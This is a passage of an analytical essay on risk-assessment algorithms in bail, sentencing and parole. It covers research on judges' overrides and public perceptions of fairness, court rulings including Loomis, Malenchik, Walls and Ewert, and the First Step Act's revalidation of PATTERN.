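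If judges don't make good use of a good forecast, one response is to give them less freedom to depart from it. A court could require a supervisor's approval for each override, or make the recommendation binding outside a short list of exceptions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's results suggest that limiting overrides would improve most judges' decisions in the courts they studied. Kentucky's experience shows that asking judges to explain their overrides isn't enough by itself, at least when nobody checks the reasons or penalises judges who ignore the score.

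But binding judges to a tool's recommendations helps only if the recommendations are good. In the two trials, a binding rule would have sharply reduced cash bail in Utah but increased it in Dane County without any clear gain in safety. It would also have ended Virginia judges' leniency towards the young, though no legislature had decided that youth should count against a defendant at sentencing. A court could bind only the judges whose overrides do harm and leave the best tenth free to override the tool. Owen's chance of having his hospital stay considered would then depend on which judge he got. That would be hard to justify to him, even if it produced the fewest mistakes.

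Louisiana has already gone further than any of these proposals. Under its parole law, no official can override a TIGER rating to give a prisoner like Calvin Alexander a hearing, which prevents both good and bad overrides. A proceduralist who thinks people are entitled to a hearing will object however accurate TIGER is. But given the findings on overrides, they can't assume a hearing would make the decision more accurate, so they have to argue that Alexander was owed one even if the board would have used it badly.

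The other response is to change the information judges receive. Developers could forecast the effect of each option, as Imai and colleagues suggest, including whether cash bail would get a defendant to court or whether a reminder would work as well. In Virginia, where judges are reluctant to punish youth, developers could report how risky a defendant is compared with others of the same age. Judges might follow such a score more consistently, and it might improve sentences more than a better forecast that they keep disregarding. The legislature would first have to decide whether youth should count for or against a defendant, which the current tool leaves to each judge.

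## Which features of a tool lead people to accept it

Courts depend on people's cooperation. If Owen's judge releases him, he has to keep his weekly appointments. Most convictions come from plea bargains, which need the defendant's agreement. Courts therefore have a practical reason to care whether people accept decisions that draw on a risk score.

Most research on this question starts from the psychologist Tom Tyler's work, which the law professor Simmons (2018) summarises in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*. Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 people about why they obeyed criminal laws, and found that believing the legal system was legitimate significantly influenced them. In another study, he and his colleagues interviewed more than 400 prisoners and found that their satisfaction with their sentences depended substantially on how fair the procedure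 had seemed, rather than on how long the sentences were. Tyler concluded that people judge an encounter with authority mainly by how they were treated, and that a fair process can keep their support even when they lose.

Later researchers have questioned the extent to which this is true. Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* cites several studies in which people who disagreed with a court's rulings tended to see the court as less legitimate.

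If Tyler is right, the accuracy of the PSA should matter less to Owen than how the court treats him. Simmons discusses four things that make a procedure seem fair, including respect, neutrality and trustworthiness. Owen's judge can still show him respect while using a score. A tool has an advantage in neutrality because it applies the same rule to everyone, although defendants who know about unequal error rates may not see it as neutral. For a tool to seem trustworthy, someone has to explain the score, because people usually think they understand why a judge decided something but don't assume this about software.

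The fourth is a chance to speak, and Simmons expects tools to do worst on this. Defendants value telling their story to the person who decides, even if it changes nothing. If Owen believes a computer has already decided his case, he will feel that he is talking to the wrong party. Simmons recommends publishing how tools work and having judges explain scores and listen to defendants. Simmons draws these predictions from Tyler's theory and didn't interview defendants about risk scores.

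### Varying the process and the result

Simmons surveyed about 600 members of the public, recruited online. All read the same story about a man arrested for armed robbery, but some read that an experienced judge had set bail alone, and others that the judge had accepted a computer program's recommendation. Bail was either $4,000 or $20,000. With the lower bail, 84% called the process fair to the defendant when the judge acted alone and 80% when the judge followed the program. With the higher bail, the figures were 81% and 83%.

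Neither the program nor the amount made much difference, which seems to fit Tyler's findings. But the survey was a weak test of whether a fair process makes up for a bad result. Most people who read about the $4,000 bail thought it was too low, so they had no reason to think the defendant had suffered. Fewer than a fifth of those who read about the $20,000 bail thought it was too high.

Simmons also told participants that the program was highly accurate. He describes a larger study, of 3,369 people, in which A.J. Wang found that this information matters a great deal. Without it, people thought consulting an algorithm was less fair than consulting sentencing guidelines or a psychologist, and assumed the algorithm was less accurate. When Wang told them the algorithm was more accurate, they preferred it 66% of the time, but they still disliked it when it was only as accurate as the alternatives.

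Waldman and Martin separated process from results more fully. They wrote short descriptions of government decisions, including who gets parole and which potholes get repaired, and varied the source of the data, the share of decisions that turned out wrong (10% to 50%) and the oversight. Each participant rated 30 descriptions from −100 to 100 by how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. One group of 294 people rated decisions made by software, and another of 305 rated decisions made by people.

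| Who decided | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| People | −9 |
| Software, with no notice or oversight | −26 |
| Software, with notice to citizens | −4 |
| Software, with a professional hired to oversee it | 9 |

Participants rated parole decisions by software −13 on average, the lowest of the five types, and pothole repairs 2. These low ratings partly reflect the high error rates in the descriptions. Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by about 11 points for software and 15 for people, so participants were somewhat more forgiving of errors by software.

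Hiring an overseer raised the rating of software about as much as cutting its error rate from 40% to 10%. The comparison held the error rate constant, so participants gave credit for oversight even though the overseen software made just as many mistakes. They may have valued having a responsible person for its own sake, as a procedural account would suggest, or they may have assumed that the overseer would correct the mistakes. The ratings fit both explanations. For parole, an overseer added 19 points compared with only notifying citizens, but for potholes the difference was negligible.

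The outcome of police action had a larger effect in a British experiment than Tyler's work might suggest. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) asked 642 people to read about either a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search some men or an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a high-crime area. The officer relied on either personal experience or an algorithm, and the action either succeeded or failed.

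A successful outcome raised trust in the decision by 0.46, and relying on an officer's experience raised it by 0.31, on a scale where individual scores typically varied by about 0.8. People preferred experience only for the decision about the high-crime area. For the stop and search, they trusted both methods equally, perhaps because they already suspected officers of bias.

Participants also thought successful decisions were less biased. In the stop-and-search story, the sergeant had the same information whether or not the search found anything, so success couldn't show that the decision had been impartial. If the public judges risk tools the same way, one notorious crime by a released defendant could make a fair procedure seem biased.

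### How much a human has to do

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether people see a hearing before a machine as less fair than one before a human judge. According to NCSC (2023), an American organisation that supports state courts, three of their scenarios concerned a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter. The person whose case was heard always lost, so a better result couldn't explain a preference for either judge. People generally saw the human judge as fairer, but Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that in some circumstances a robot court seemed no less fair.

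Few courts propose to remove the judge, however, so it is more useful to know how much the judge has to do. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for policing, school admissions and settling refugees. Participants didn't learn the result of any case. They rated fairness from 1 to 7:

| Procedure | All three settings | Policing only |
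| --- | --- | --- |
| Official decides without software | 4.89 | 4.51 |
| Official always does a separate analysis as well as using software | 5.20 | 5.02 |
| Official usually just follows the software | 4.84 | 4.74 |
| Software decides | 4.64 | 4.50 |

People liked the combination of software and careful human analysis best, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They liked software alone least and rated it less fair than an official alone, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate. This suggests that they cared about having a person involved for reasons other than accuracy.

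The differences are small, though, and every procedure scored above the middle of the scale. In the policing story, which involved forecasting which areas of a city would have violent crime, an officer alone scored no higher than software alone. Human judgment may therefore add little to perceived fairness in criminal justice, at least when the human is a police officer, though the result might be different for a judge.

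People saw an official who usually followed the software as about as fair as one who worked without it. A newer and larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), found the same for courts in two experiments with 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. The difference disappeared among white participants and conservatives but only shrank among Black liberals.

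Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", the use of token human review to make a flawed algorithm acceptable. The danger is greater if Green is right that people mostly can't correct a tool's mistakes even when they try.

### Which facts people think a tool may use

People also care about what goes into a score. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. They asked whether it was fair to use each kind to decide on bail. These are the answers of the 196 participants recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks:

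| Information about the defendant | Share who thought it fair to use |
| --- | --- |
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

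The other 380 participants, whom a survey firm chose to resemble the US population, ranked the ten in a similar order but agreed with one another less. Apart from age, which the survey didn't cover, every factor in the PSA falls under the first two rows. COMPAS uses all ten, and a majority thought five of them were unfair to use.

Most of their reasons had little to do with discrimination. In a pilot survey, people cited the information's relevance to the decision in explaining 74% of their answers. More than 40% of the answers mentioned whether the information could be assessed reliably, and a similar share mentioned whether what it described made a person more likely to misbehave on bail. Privacy and whether people could change what the information described also influenced the judgments. Jorgensen's demand that people be able to control what counts against them therefore has some public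 support, and many participants would exclude neighbourhood and education, as she would.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that people disagreed less about morality than about facts. Two people might agree that it is unfair to use a factor that doesn't affect conduct, but disagree about whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood affects it. A single statistical model could predict about 88% of the answers in the smaller sample from how each person had described the information. Better evidence might settle some disputes about inputs. But participants weren't told how much each kind of information improved the forecast, and Wang's results suggest that some would change their minds if leaving out a defendant's neighbourhood led to more mistakes.

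### What professionals say and what they do

Lawyers and police officers know more about the courts than most survey participants, and some of them use these tools. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or policing, about 3% of them current or former judges. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could change their own. Kennedy and colleagues attributed the second estimate at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant, but the number was the same in each case.

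The researchers measured the weight participants gave to advice by how far they moved their estimates towards it. Someone who first estimated 40%, saw advice of 60% and changed to 50% gave the advice half weight. In about four-fifths of cases, participants gave the advice less than half weight. They gave advice from an algorithm 6% more weight than advice from a judge, and advice from a judge 12% more weight than advice from a survey. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the algorithm's lead over the judge was too small to rule out chance.

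Participants' later comments often didn't match what they had done. One complained that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every estimate to match the algorithm's. Two who said they trusted the algorithm gave its advice 10% less weight than the average participant did, and another, who called algorithms good, gave it none. In a separate experiment on the length of criminal sentences, participants relied on an algorithm about as much as on a judge. They relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

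This is a reason to be cautious about all the surveys. If a lawyer who claims to distrust algorithms can follow one a minute later, a member of the public who calls a tool unfair might still obey a court that uses it. Someone who approves of a tool in a questionnaire might also feel differently after being kept in jail because of it.

### From acceptance to legitimacy

Most participants in these experiments were judging what happened to someone else. The prisoners in Tyler's study had more at stake, but they were talking about their sentences, not risk scores. A person like Glenn Rodríguez, who believed COMPAS had used a wrong answer about him, might be much less impressed by token review than a paid participant reading about it.

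Suppose a county truthfully announces that a judge reviews every recommendation its tool makes, but each review takes ten seconds and the judge almost never disagrees. The experiments suggest that many people would find this about as fair as an ordinary court. Their approval would be a poor reason to think the county had a right to detain anyone, because it would depend on a false impression of what the judge does. Tyler himself warned that procedures that only look fair can create a "false consciousness" that lets authorities abuse their position. The chance to speak carries the same risk, since people value it even when nobody will act on what they say.

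Distrust can be mistaken. Wang's participants assumed that algorithms were less accurate than experts, so they would presumably have objected even to a tool that was more accurate. But Purves and Davis argue that when a county keeps its formula secret, residents may be right to withhold their trust even if the formula is excellent.

An outcome-based account treats acceptance as one result among others. If people who think a court is fair are more likely to come back to it and obey the law, a tool that they accept has an advantage over an equally accurate tool that they resent. A county would need to measure conduct as well as opinion to show that its tool has this advantage. The account also implies, uncomfortably, that a false assurance of careful review would count in a tool's favour for as long as people believed it. An outcome theorist can answer that such deceptions tend to come out,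 and that people who think someone is checking the tool have less reason to look for mistakes. Whether these harms outweigh the benefits would depend on the case.

On a procedural account, approval in a survey doesn't authorise a risk tool. Survey respondents haven't agreed to be governed by the tool, and a majority who will never be scored can't consent on behalf of those who will. Because these tools affect Black defendants so heavily, the remaining doubts among Black liberals in the 2026 study count for more on this account than they do in a survey average. Surveys can still help officials learn which reasons people would accept. For example, a public hearing on COMPAS should address the strong objections to using a defendant's schooling or friends.

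On both accounts, it matters whether people would still accept a tool if they had accurate information about it. Researchers could tell one group only that a judge reviews each score, and tell another how long the reviews take, how often the judge departs from the score and how often the tool is wrong. If approval were much lower in the second group, a county could no longer cite the first group's approval to defend its tool.

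## How courts have weighed accuracy against openness

When someone challenges a risk score in court, judges decide whether using the tool was lawful, not whether it was legitimate. But challengers usually complain that nobody has shown the tool to be accurate, or that they couldn't find out how it scored them, so judges have had to decide how much each complaint matters.

### Indiana's rule on risk scores

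Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. Probation staff gave him a high-risk score of 41 on the LSI-R, the tool Pennsylvania uses in parole decisions. Another test indicated that he was probably dependent on alcohol or drugs. The trial judge mentioned these results twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended. Malenchik appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly treated the scores as an aggravating factor, a fact that justifies a harsher sentence.

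In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence. It held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating factor and can't determine the overall length of a sentence. Judges may use it to decide how a person serves the sentence, such as whether to suspend part of it or what treatment to order. The court thought other facts, including Malenchik's long criminal record and his dishonesty, supported his sentence without the scores. In a related case that the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) summarised, the court found that a judge did not err in disregarding a defendant's LSI-R score.

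The court had a good reason for this limit, because the LSI-R's developers wrote in its manual that they never designed it to help set a just penalty. But a score that affects only how a person serves a sentence can still change how long they spend in prison. Suppose two burglars each get six years, and the judge suspends four years for the one with a low score and two for the one with a high score. The high scorer will spend two more years in prison.

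Malenchik also argued that nobody had shown the tools to be reliable enough to count as scientific evidence. The court replied that the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, but it still considered whether the tools worked. It relied on published research, including a study of offenders in Iowa, to conclude that they did, and didn't ask for a test on people in Indiana.

The court in Malenchik's case gave less weight to openness than to accuracy. Malenchik complained that defence lawyers don't get the scoring sheets before the sentencing hearing. The court answered that the results appear in the presentence report, which probation officers write for the judge and the defence can read. A defendant can therefore, it reasoned, present contrary evidence or challenge how staff carried out the assessment. Without the sheets, however, a lawyer may not know which answer to dispute. This matters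 for the LSI-R because staff must rate some items subjectively, such as a person's family life and attitudes.

### Three claims in State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed shooting charges.

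COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The presentence report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether a person went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to consider them when choosing a sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

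In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, claiming that using COMPAS had violated due process because its method was secret, it based his score on the behaviour of a group, and it took his gender into account. All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him.

Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether it had scored him correctly. He cited *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of information the defence had never seen. A Wisconsin court had later applied the same principle to less severe sentences.

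The justices thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions about his past with the answers, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could point out a wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

Access to the answers would help a defendant whose file contained someone else's arrests, but not one whose answers were all correct and whose score was wrong because programmers had entered the wrong weights, as they did with OXREC in the Netherlands. Defendants would also find it hard to argue that other facts make a score misleading without knowing whether the tool has already counted them.

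*Privatizing Sentencing*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, notes that the ruling rested partly on the judge knowing no more about COMPAS than Loomis did. This distinguishes the case from *Gardner*, where the judge had information the defence lacked. But if the judge can't check a score either, nobody in the courtroom can make sure the sentence is based on accurate information.

The justices also had little evidence that COMPAS was accurate in Wisconsin. New York had validated it, but Wisconsin had not. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that its general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but its violence scale did not. The justices said they could not evaluate this research and left sentencing judges to take the doubts into account. Outcome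 theorists should object to this as much as proceduralists do, because nobody had shown that the tool worked for the people Wisconsin was using it on.

On the claim about individual treatment, the justices agreed that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

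The justices said that letting such a score decide a sentence would raise due process problems, but that a judge who considers it with other evidence has more information about the defendant. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the justices expected judges to use similar discretion. This reasoning answers the complaint that a score stops a judge from considering anything else, but not Jorgensen's objection that some facts shouldn't count against a person at all.

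Secrecy also left the two sides disagreeing about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that it asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The justices didn't settle this disagreement, but they held that taking gender into account makes forecasts more accurate and that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge had relied on his gender.

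In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court defended COMPAS's use of gender on the grounds that it improved accuracy, although the court had no study of how accurate COMPAS was in Wisconsin. Evidence that men and women reoffend at different rates is a reason to take gender into account, but it doesn't show that a particular tool does so correctly. Loomis might have had a stronger case if he had also made an equal protection claim, because equal protection limits the government's power to treat people differently by gender even when the statistics are accurate.

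### Warnings in place of the formula

Although Loomis lost, the ruling restricted how judges in Wisconsin can use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat a score as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

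These limits are hard to reconcile with one use the justices allowed, which was diverting low-risk people from prison. If a judge spares one defendant prison because of a low score and imprisons an otherwise similar defendant with a high score, the scores have helped decide who goes to prison.

The justices also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores.
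- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

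The list of warnings can change, so officials could remove the one about validation once someone had done a study. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the tool's developer also says he didn't design it for sentencing.

It isn't clear what a judge should do with these warnings. Suppose a judge sentencing a Black defendant with a score of 8 reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders. The judge doesn't learn how large the error might be or whether it affects this defendant. The judge could ignore the score, guess at a correction or use it anyway. Someone who had inspected the formula and tested it on local records could give much more useful advice.

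EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) reports a related criticism from Citron, who called the court's faith in secret techniques unwarranted because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If she is right, judges may read the warnings and still give the score too much weight. Freeman (2016) also argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

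The judge who sentenced Loomis hadn't seen most of these warnings. The justices upheld the sentence anyway because they concluded the judge had given the score "little or no weight". At a hearing after sentencing, the judge had said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but it is hard to verify, and at sentencing the judge had named the risk assessment as one of the reasons for ruling out probation. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, lawyers' accounts of how they used an algorithm often didn't match what they had done, which is a reason for caution about the judge's statement.

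Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that the due process question shouldn't depend on whether a score was "determinative". The requirement that other reasons independently support the sentence has a similar weakness. If a judge would have given the same sentence without the score, the score did no harm but also wasn't useful. If the score led the judge to choose the harsher of two sentences that the other reasons could each have supported, it harmed the defendant, who still can't examine how the tool produced it.

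Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separate opinions, called concurrences. In hers, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but that relying on it would violate due process. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply when a judge gives several reasons at once.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they consider it. A higher court could then review that discussion, but a judge can't say much about undisclosed weights. Abrahamson also admitted that the justices hadn't understood COMPAS, even though they repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked, because they got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief about its history and accuracy, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's objection.

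The justices didn't discuss letting a defence expert examine the formula under a confidentiality order. Competitors still wouldn't have seen it, and Loomis could have found out whether his score was correct. He had instead asked the court to bar judges from considering COMPAS at sentencing, and the court allowed them to consider it without anyone inspecting the formula. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2017.

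### The full assessment in Kansas

That same month, John Keith Walls won an appeal in Kansas by asking for something much easier to provide. He had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the normal sentence was probation. The LSI-R rated him high risk, which allowed the judge to have him supervised by a community corrections programme instead of the court's own probation staff. Walls thought the rating was wrong because his prior record contained only nonviolent misdemeanours and he had no alcohol or drug problem.

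The defendant's lawyer asked for the LSI-R assessment but got only the cover page, which gave scores for broad areas. A Kansas statute requires judges to give the defence the presentence report and "other diagnostic reports". The trial judge decided the LSI-R didn't count as a diagnostic report because no medical professional had prepared it.

In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals cancelled Walls's sentence because the defence had been denied access to his LSI-R risk assessment. The court held that the statute plainly gave the defence a right to see the assessment as part of the presentence report, and that withholding it had violated due process. Under Kansas law, a judge could order community corrections only for someone whom the LSI-R rated as at least moderate risk. The trial judge therefore had to rely on the score, and Walls could not challenge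 the information behind it. The court ordered a new sentencing at which he would have the questions, the answers and the points for each.

The appeal judges cared about whether Walls had a chance to look for mistakes in his LSI-R assessment, which is a procedural standard. He didn't have to show that the tool was inaccurate, or even that his own assessment contained a mistake. An outcome theorist could support the same rule because defendants who see their assessments will correct some errors, but would have less reason to overturn a particular sentence if the score turned out to be right.

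Walls would be able to work out how far a disputed answer had raised his total, which Loomis couldn't do because he could see his answers but not how much they counted. Glenn Rodríguez needed this information when he tried to show a parole board that one wrong answer mattered. However, the judges in Walls's case excluded proprietary material from their order because he hadn't asked for any, so they didn't decide what should happen if a company claims that the points themselves are a trade secret. They also didn't designate the opinion for publication, which limits its force as a precedent.

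Indiana's court had considered the same tool and seen nothing wrong with withholding the scoring sheets from the defence. The cases differ legally because Indiana's judges could choose whether to use the score, while Kansas law made it a condition of stricter probation. But Malenchik went to prison, while Walls faced only closer supervision, so Malenchik would have had the stronger claim to see his assessment if that right depended on what was at stake.

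The reasoning in *Walls* seems to apply strongly to Louisiana's parole law, under which a TIGER rating alone can prevent a hearing. But a Kansas ruling doesn't bind Louisiana's courts, and prison and parole decisions may not carry the same due process protections as sentencing.

### A duty to test in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert challenged the validity of five tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess prisoners for psychopathy or for the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. He is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. Officials considered some of the tools' results when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

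Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service admitted it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint and told him it was reviewing its tools. Courts then rejected his first legal challenge as premature because the review was still under way. The Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre, also recounts that the service had never completed the research it promised.

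In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that the prison service had broken a law requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The government argued that the law required only accurate records, so staff had to write down a risk score correctly but didn't have to check whether it predicted anything. The two dissenting judges largely agreed. The majority replied that the government valued risk tools because they were supposed to be objective and scientific, which made it more important to test them.

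A lower court had required Ewert to prove that the tools were wrong, but the majority instead asked whether the service had taken reasonable steps to find out. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 and could have done the research. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. The majority ruled that to keep using these five, the service would at least have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might then have to change how it used them or stop using them.

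An outcome theorist should welcome this, especially since the majority pointed out that an untested tool might underestimate risk and endanger the public. But the duty is also procedural, because the service broke the law by failing to check the tools and would still have broken it if later research had shown that they were accurate.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because they required more proof. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. His own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were probably affected by cultural bias but couldn't say whether the effect was tolerable or serious. That wasn't enough, because a tool can work less well for one group and still predict better than chance. Ewert's equality claim failed because he couldn't prove that the tools overestimated the risk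 posed by Indigenous prisoners, and the prison service hadn't done the research that might have proved it.

He won only a declaration, a formal statement that the service had broken the law. It didn't cancel any decision about him, and he would have needed new proceedings to challenge one. The judges also didn't restore an earlier order that had stopped the service from using the tools' results in his case. After 18 years, he had established that officials should have tested the tools, but he still didn't know whether their results for him were wrong.

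### Matches that nobody can explain

European Union law requires governments to screen air passenger data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A government unit compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that these criteria are profiles drawn from earlier investigations and meant to identify suspects the police don't yet know about. A passenger whom the system flags may want to know why, just as a defendant does, even though the system doesn't predict reoffending.

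The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed it to continue with limits. The court noted that automated screening has a "fairly substantial margin of error", partly because it uses unverified data. An official therefore has to review each match to decide whether the authorities need to act.

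The judges also prohibited self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes two reasons for this. One is that officials can't set criteria in advance if the software can rewrite them. The other is that people might be unable to understand why a program had produced a match. Passengers would then lose their right to an effective remedy, because they couldn't show a judge what was wrong with a decision that nobody could explain.

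Neither reason depends on how many mistakes the software makes. A self-learning system with half the error rate would still be unlawful if it could change its own criteria without review. Of the five rulings, this one conflicts most directly with the view that good results are enough. An outcome theorist could accept the ruling only by arguing that such systems would do worse in the long run because people couldn't find and correct their errors.

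The prohibition would not cover the PSA or an ordinary fixed formula, since neither changes itself while in use. But the argument about remedies could apply more widely. Loomis couldn't find out why COMPAS had rated him high risk either, although the obstacle was a company's secrecy rather than the software's complexity. Wisconsin's justices thought a warning to the judge was enough, but a warning doesn't solve the problem if a person's inability to understand a result makes a remedy ineffective.

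### Validity, access or neither

The five courts required different things:

| Ruling | Evidence that the tool works | Access for the person affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Malenchik* | Studies from other places were enough | Results, but not the scoring sheets |
| *Loomis* | No local study required, but judges must know there isn't one | Scores and answers, but not the weights |
| *Walls* | Not considered | Questions, answers and points |
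| *Ewert* | Research on Indigenous prisoners | Not at issue |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | No validation required, but an official must review each match | Reasons that a person can understand and challenge |

The Wisconsin Supreme Court came closest to requiring neither accuracy nor openness. In Loomis, the tool's formula was secret and the tool had not been validated locally. The court could have required strong evidence that the tool worked or, without that evidence, let the defence examine it for faults. The best defence of the ruling, that Loomis's score made no difference to his sentence, supports upholding that sentence but not letting other judges use the scores.

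None of the courts required both validation and full access, and either one alone can miss serious errors. Walls could have checked every answer on his assessment without learning whether the LSI-R predicted reoffending in Kansas. Research could show that Canada's tools work well for Indigenous prisoners in general, but it wouldn't reveal whether an official had entered the wrong facts about Ewert.

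The rulings differ partly because the courts viewed accuracy and openness differently, and partly because of the statutes involved. Ewert won because a statute required the prison service to check its information, but he lost when he relied on the constitution alone. Walls won on both due process and statutory grounds, but his due process argument depended on a law that required the judge to use the score. Loomis had no comparable statute. Without one, a person may have to prove that a tool is inaccurate or biased, which usually requires data that only the government or the vendor has.

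## What legislatures and agencies have required

Eric Loomis could not point to a Wisconsin statute that required anyone to test COMPAS or let him examine it. Some legislatures have imposed such duties, but their requirements differ. The US Congress required regular testing, Idaho required openness, and Virginia required a human decision-maker. Pennsylvania held years of public hearings. The European Union combined several of these measures.

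### Regular testing under the First Step Act

The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, lets many federal prisoners earn time credits by taking part in classes, work and treatment. They get 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, and another five if they keep a minimum or low risk rating from a tool called PATTERN. Only prisoners with one of those two ratings can use the credits to leave prison earlier. GPB (2022) reported that the top federal public defender in New York told Congress that the PATTERN score directly affects how long people spend in prison.

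PATTERN adds points for factors such as youth, past crimes and breaches of prison rules, and subtracts points for others, such as finishing courses. One score predicts any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, and another predicts an arrest for violence. Men and women have separate scales. If a prisoner's two scores fall in different risk categories, the prisoner is placed in the higher one.

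The Act requires the attorney general to "review, validate, and release publicly" the system every year, and to look for unwarranted disparities between groups. The *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, reports the results of the first review. Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, examined the data and code the developers had used. They found that three items were given the wrong number of points and that one cut-off was wrong. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, for example, a long criminal record added 20 points when it should have added 10.

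The consultants also found mistakes in the statistical work behind the points. The developers' code had counted taking part in a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. When the consultants corrected these mistakes and reran the analysis, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

They then rescored 130,669 people in custody. The corrections moved 5,478 of them, about 4%, across the line between low and medium risk. 2,893 moved down to low risk and 2,585 moved up out of low risk, so the mistakes had helped nearly as many people as they had harmed. The National Institute of Justice wrote that nobody's ability to earn credits had suffered, because the pandemic had stopped prisoners from taking part in programmes. But prisons had also used the scores as one factor in deciding who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic,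 so a wrong rating could have affected those decisions.

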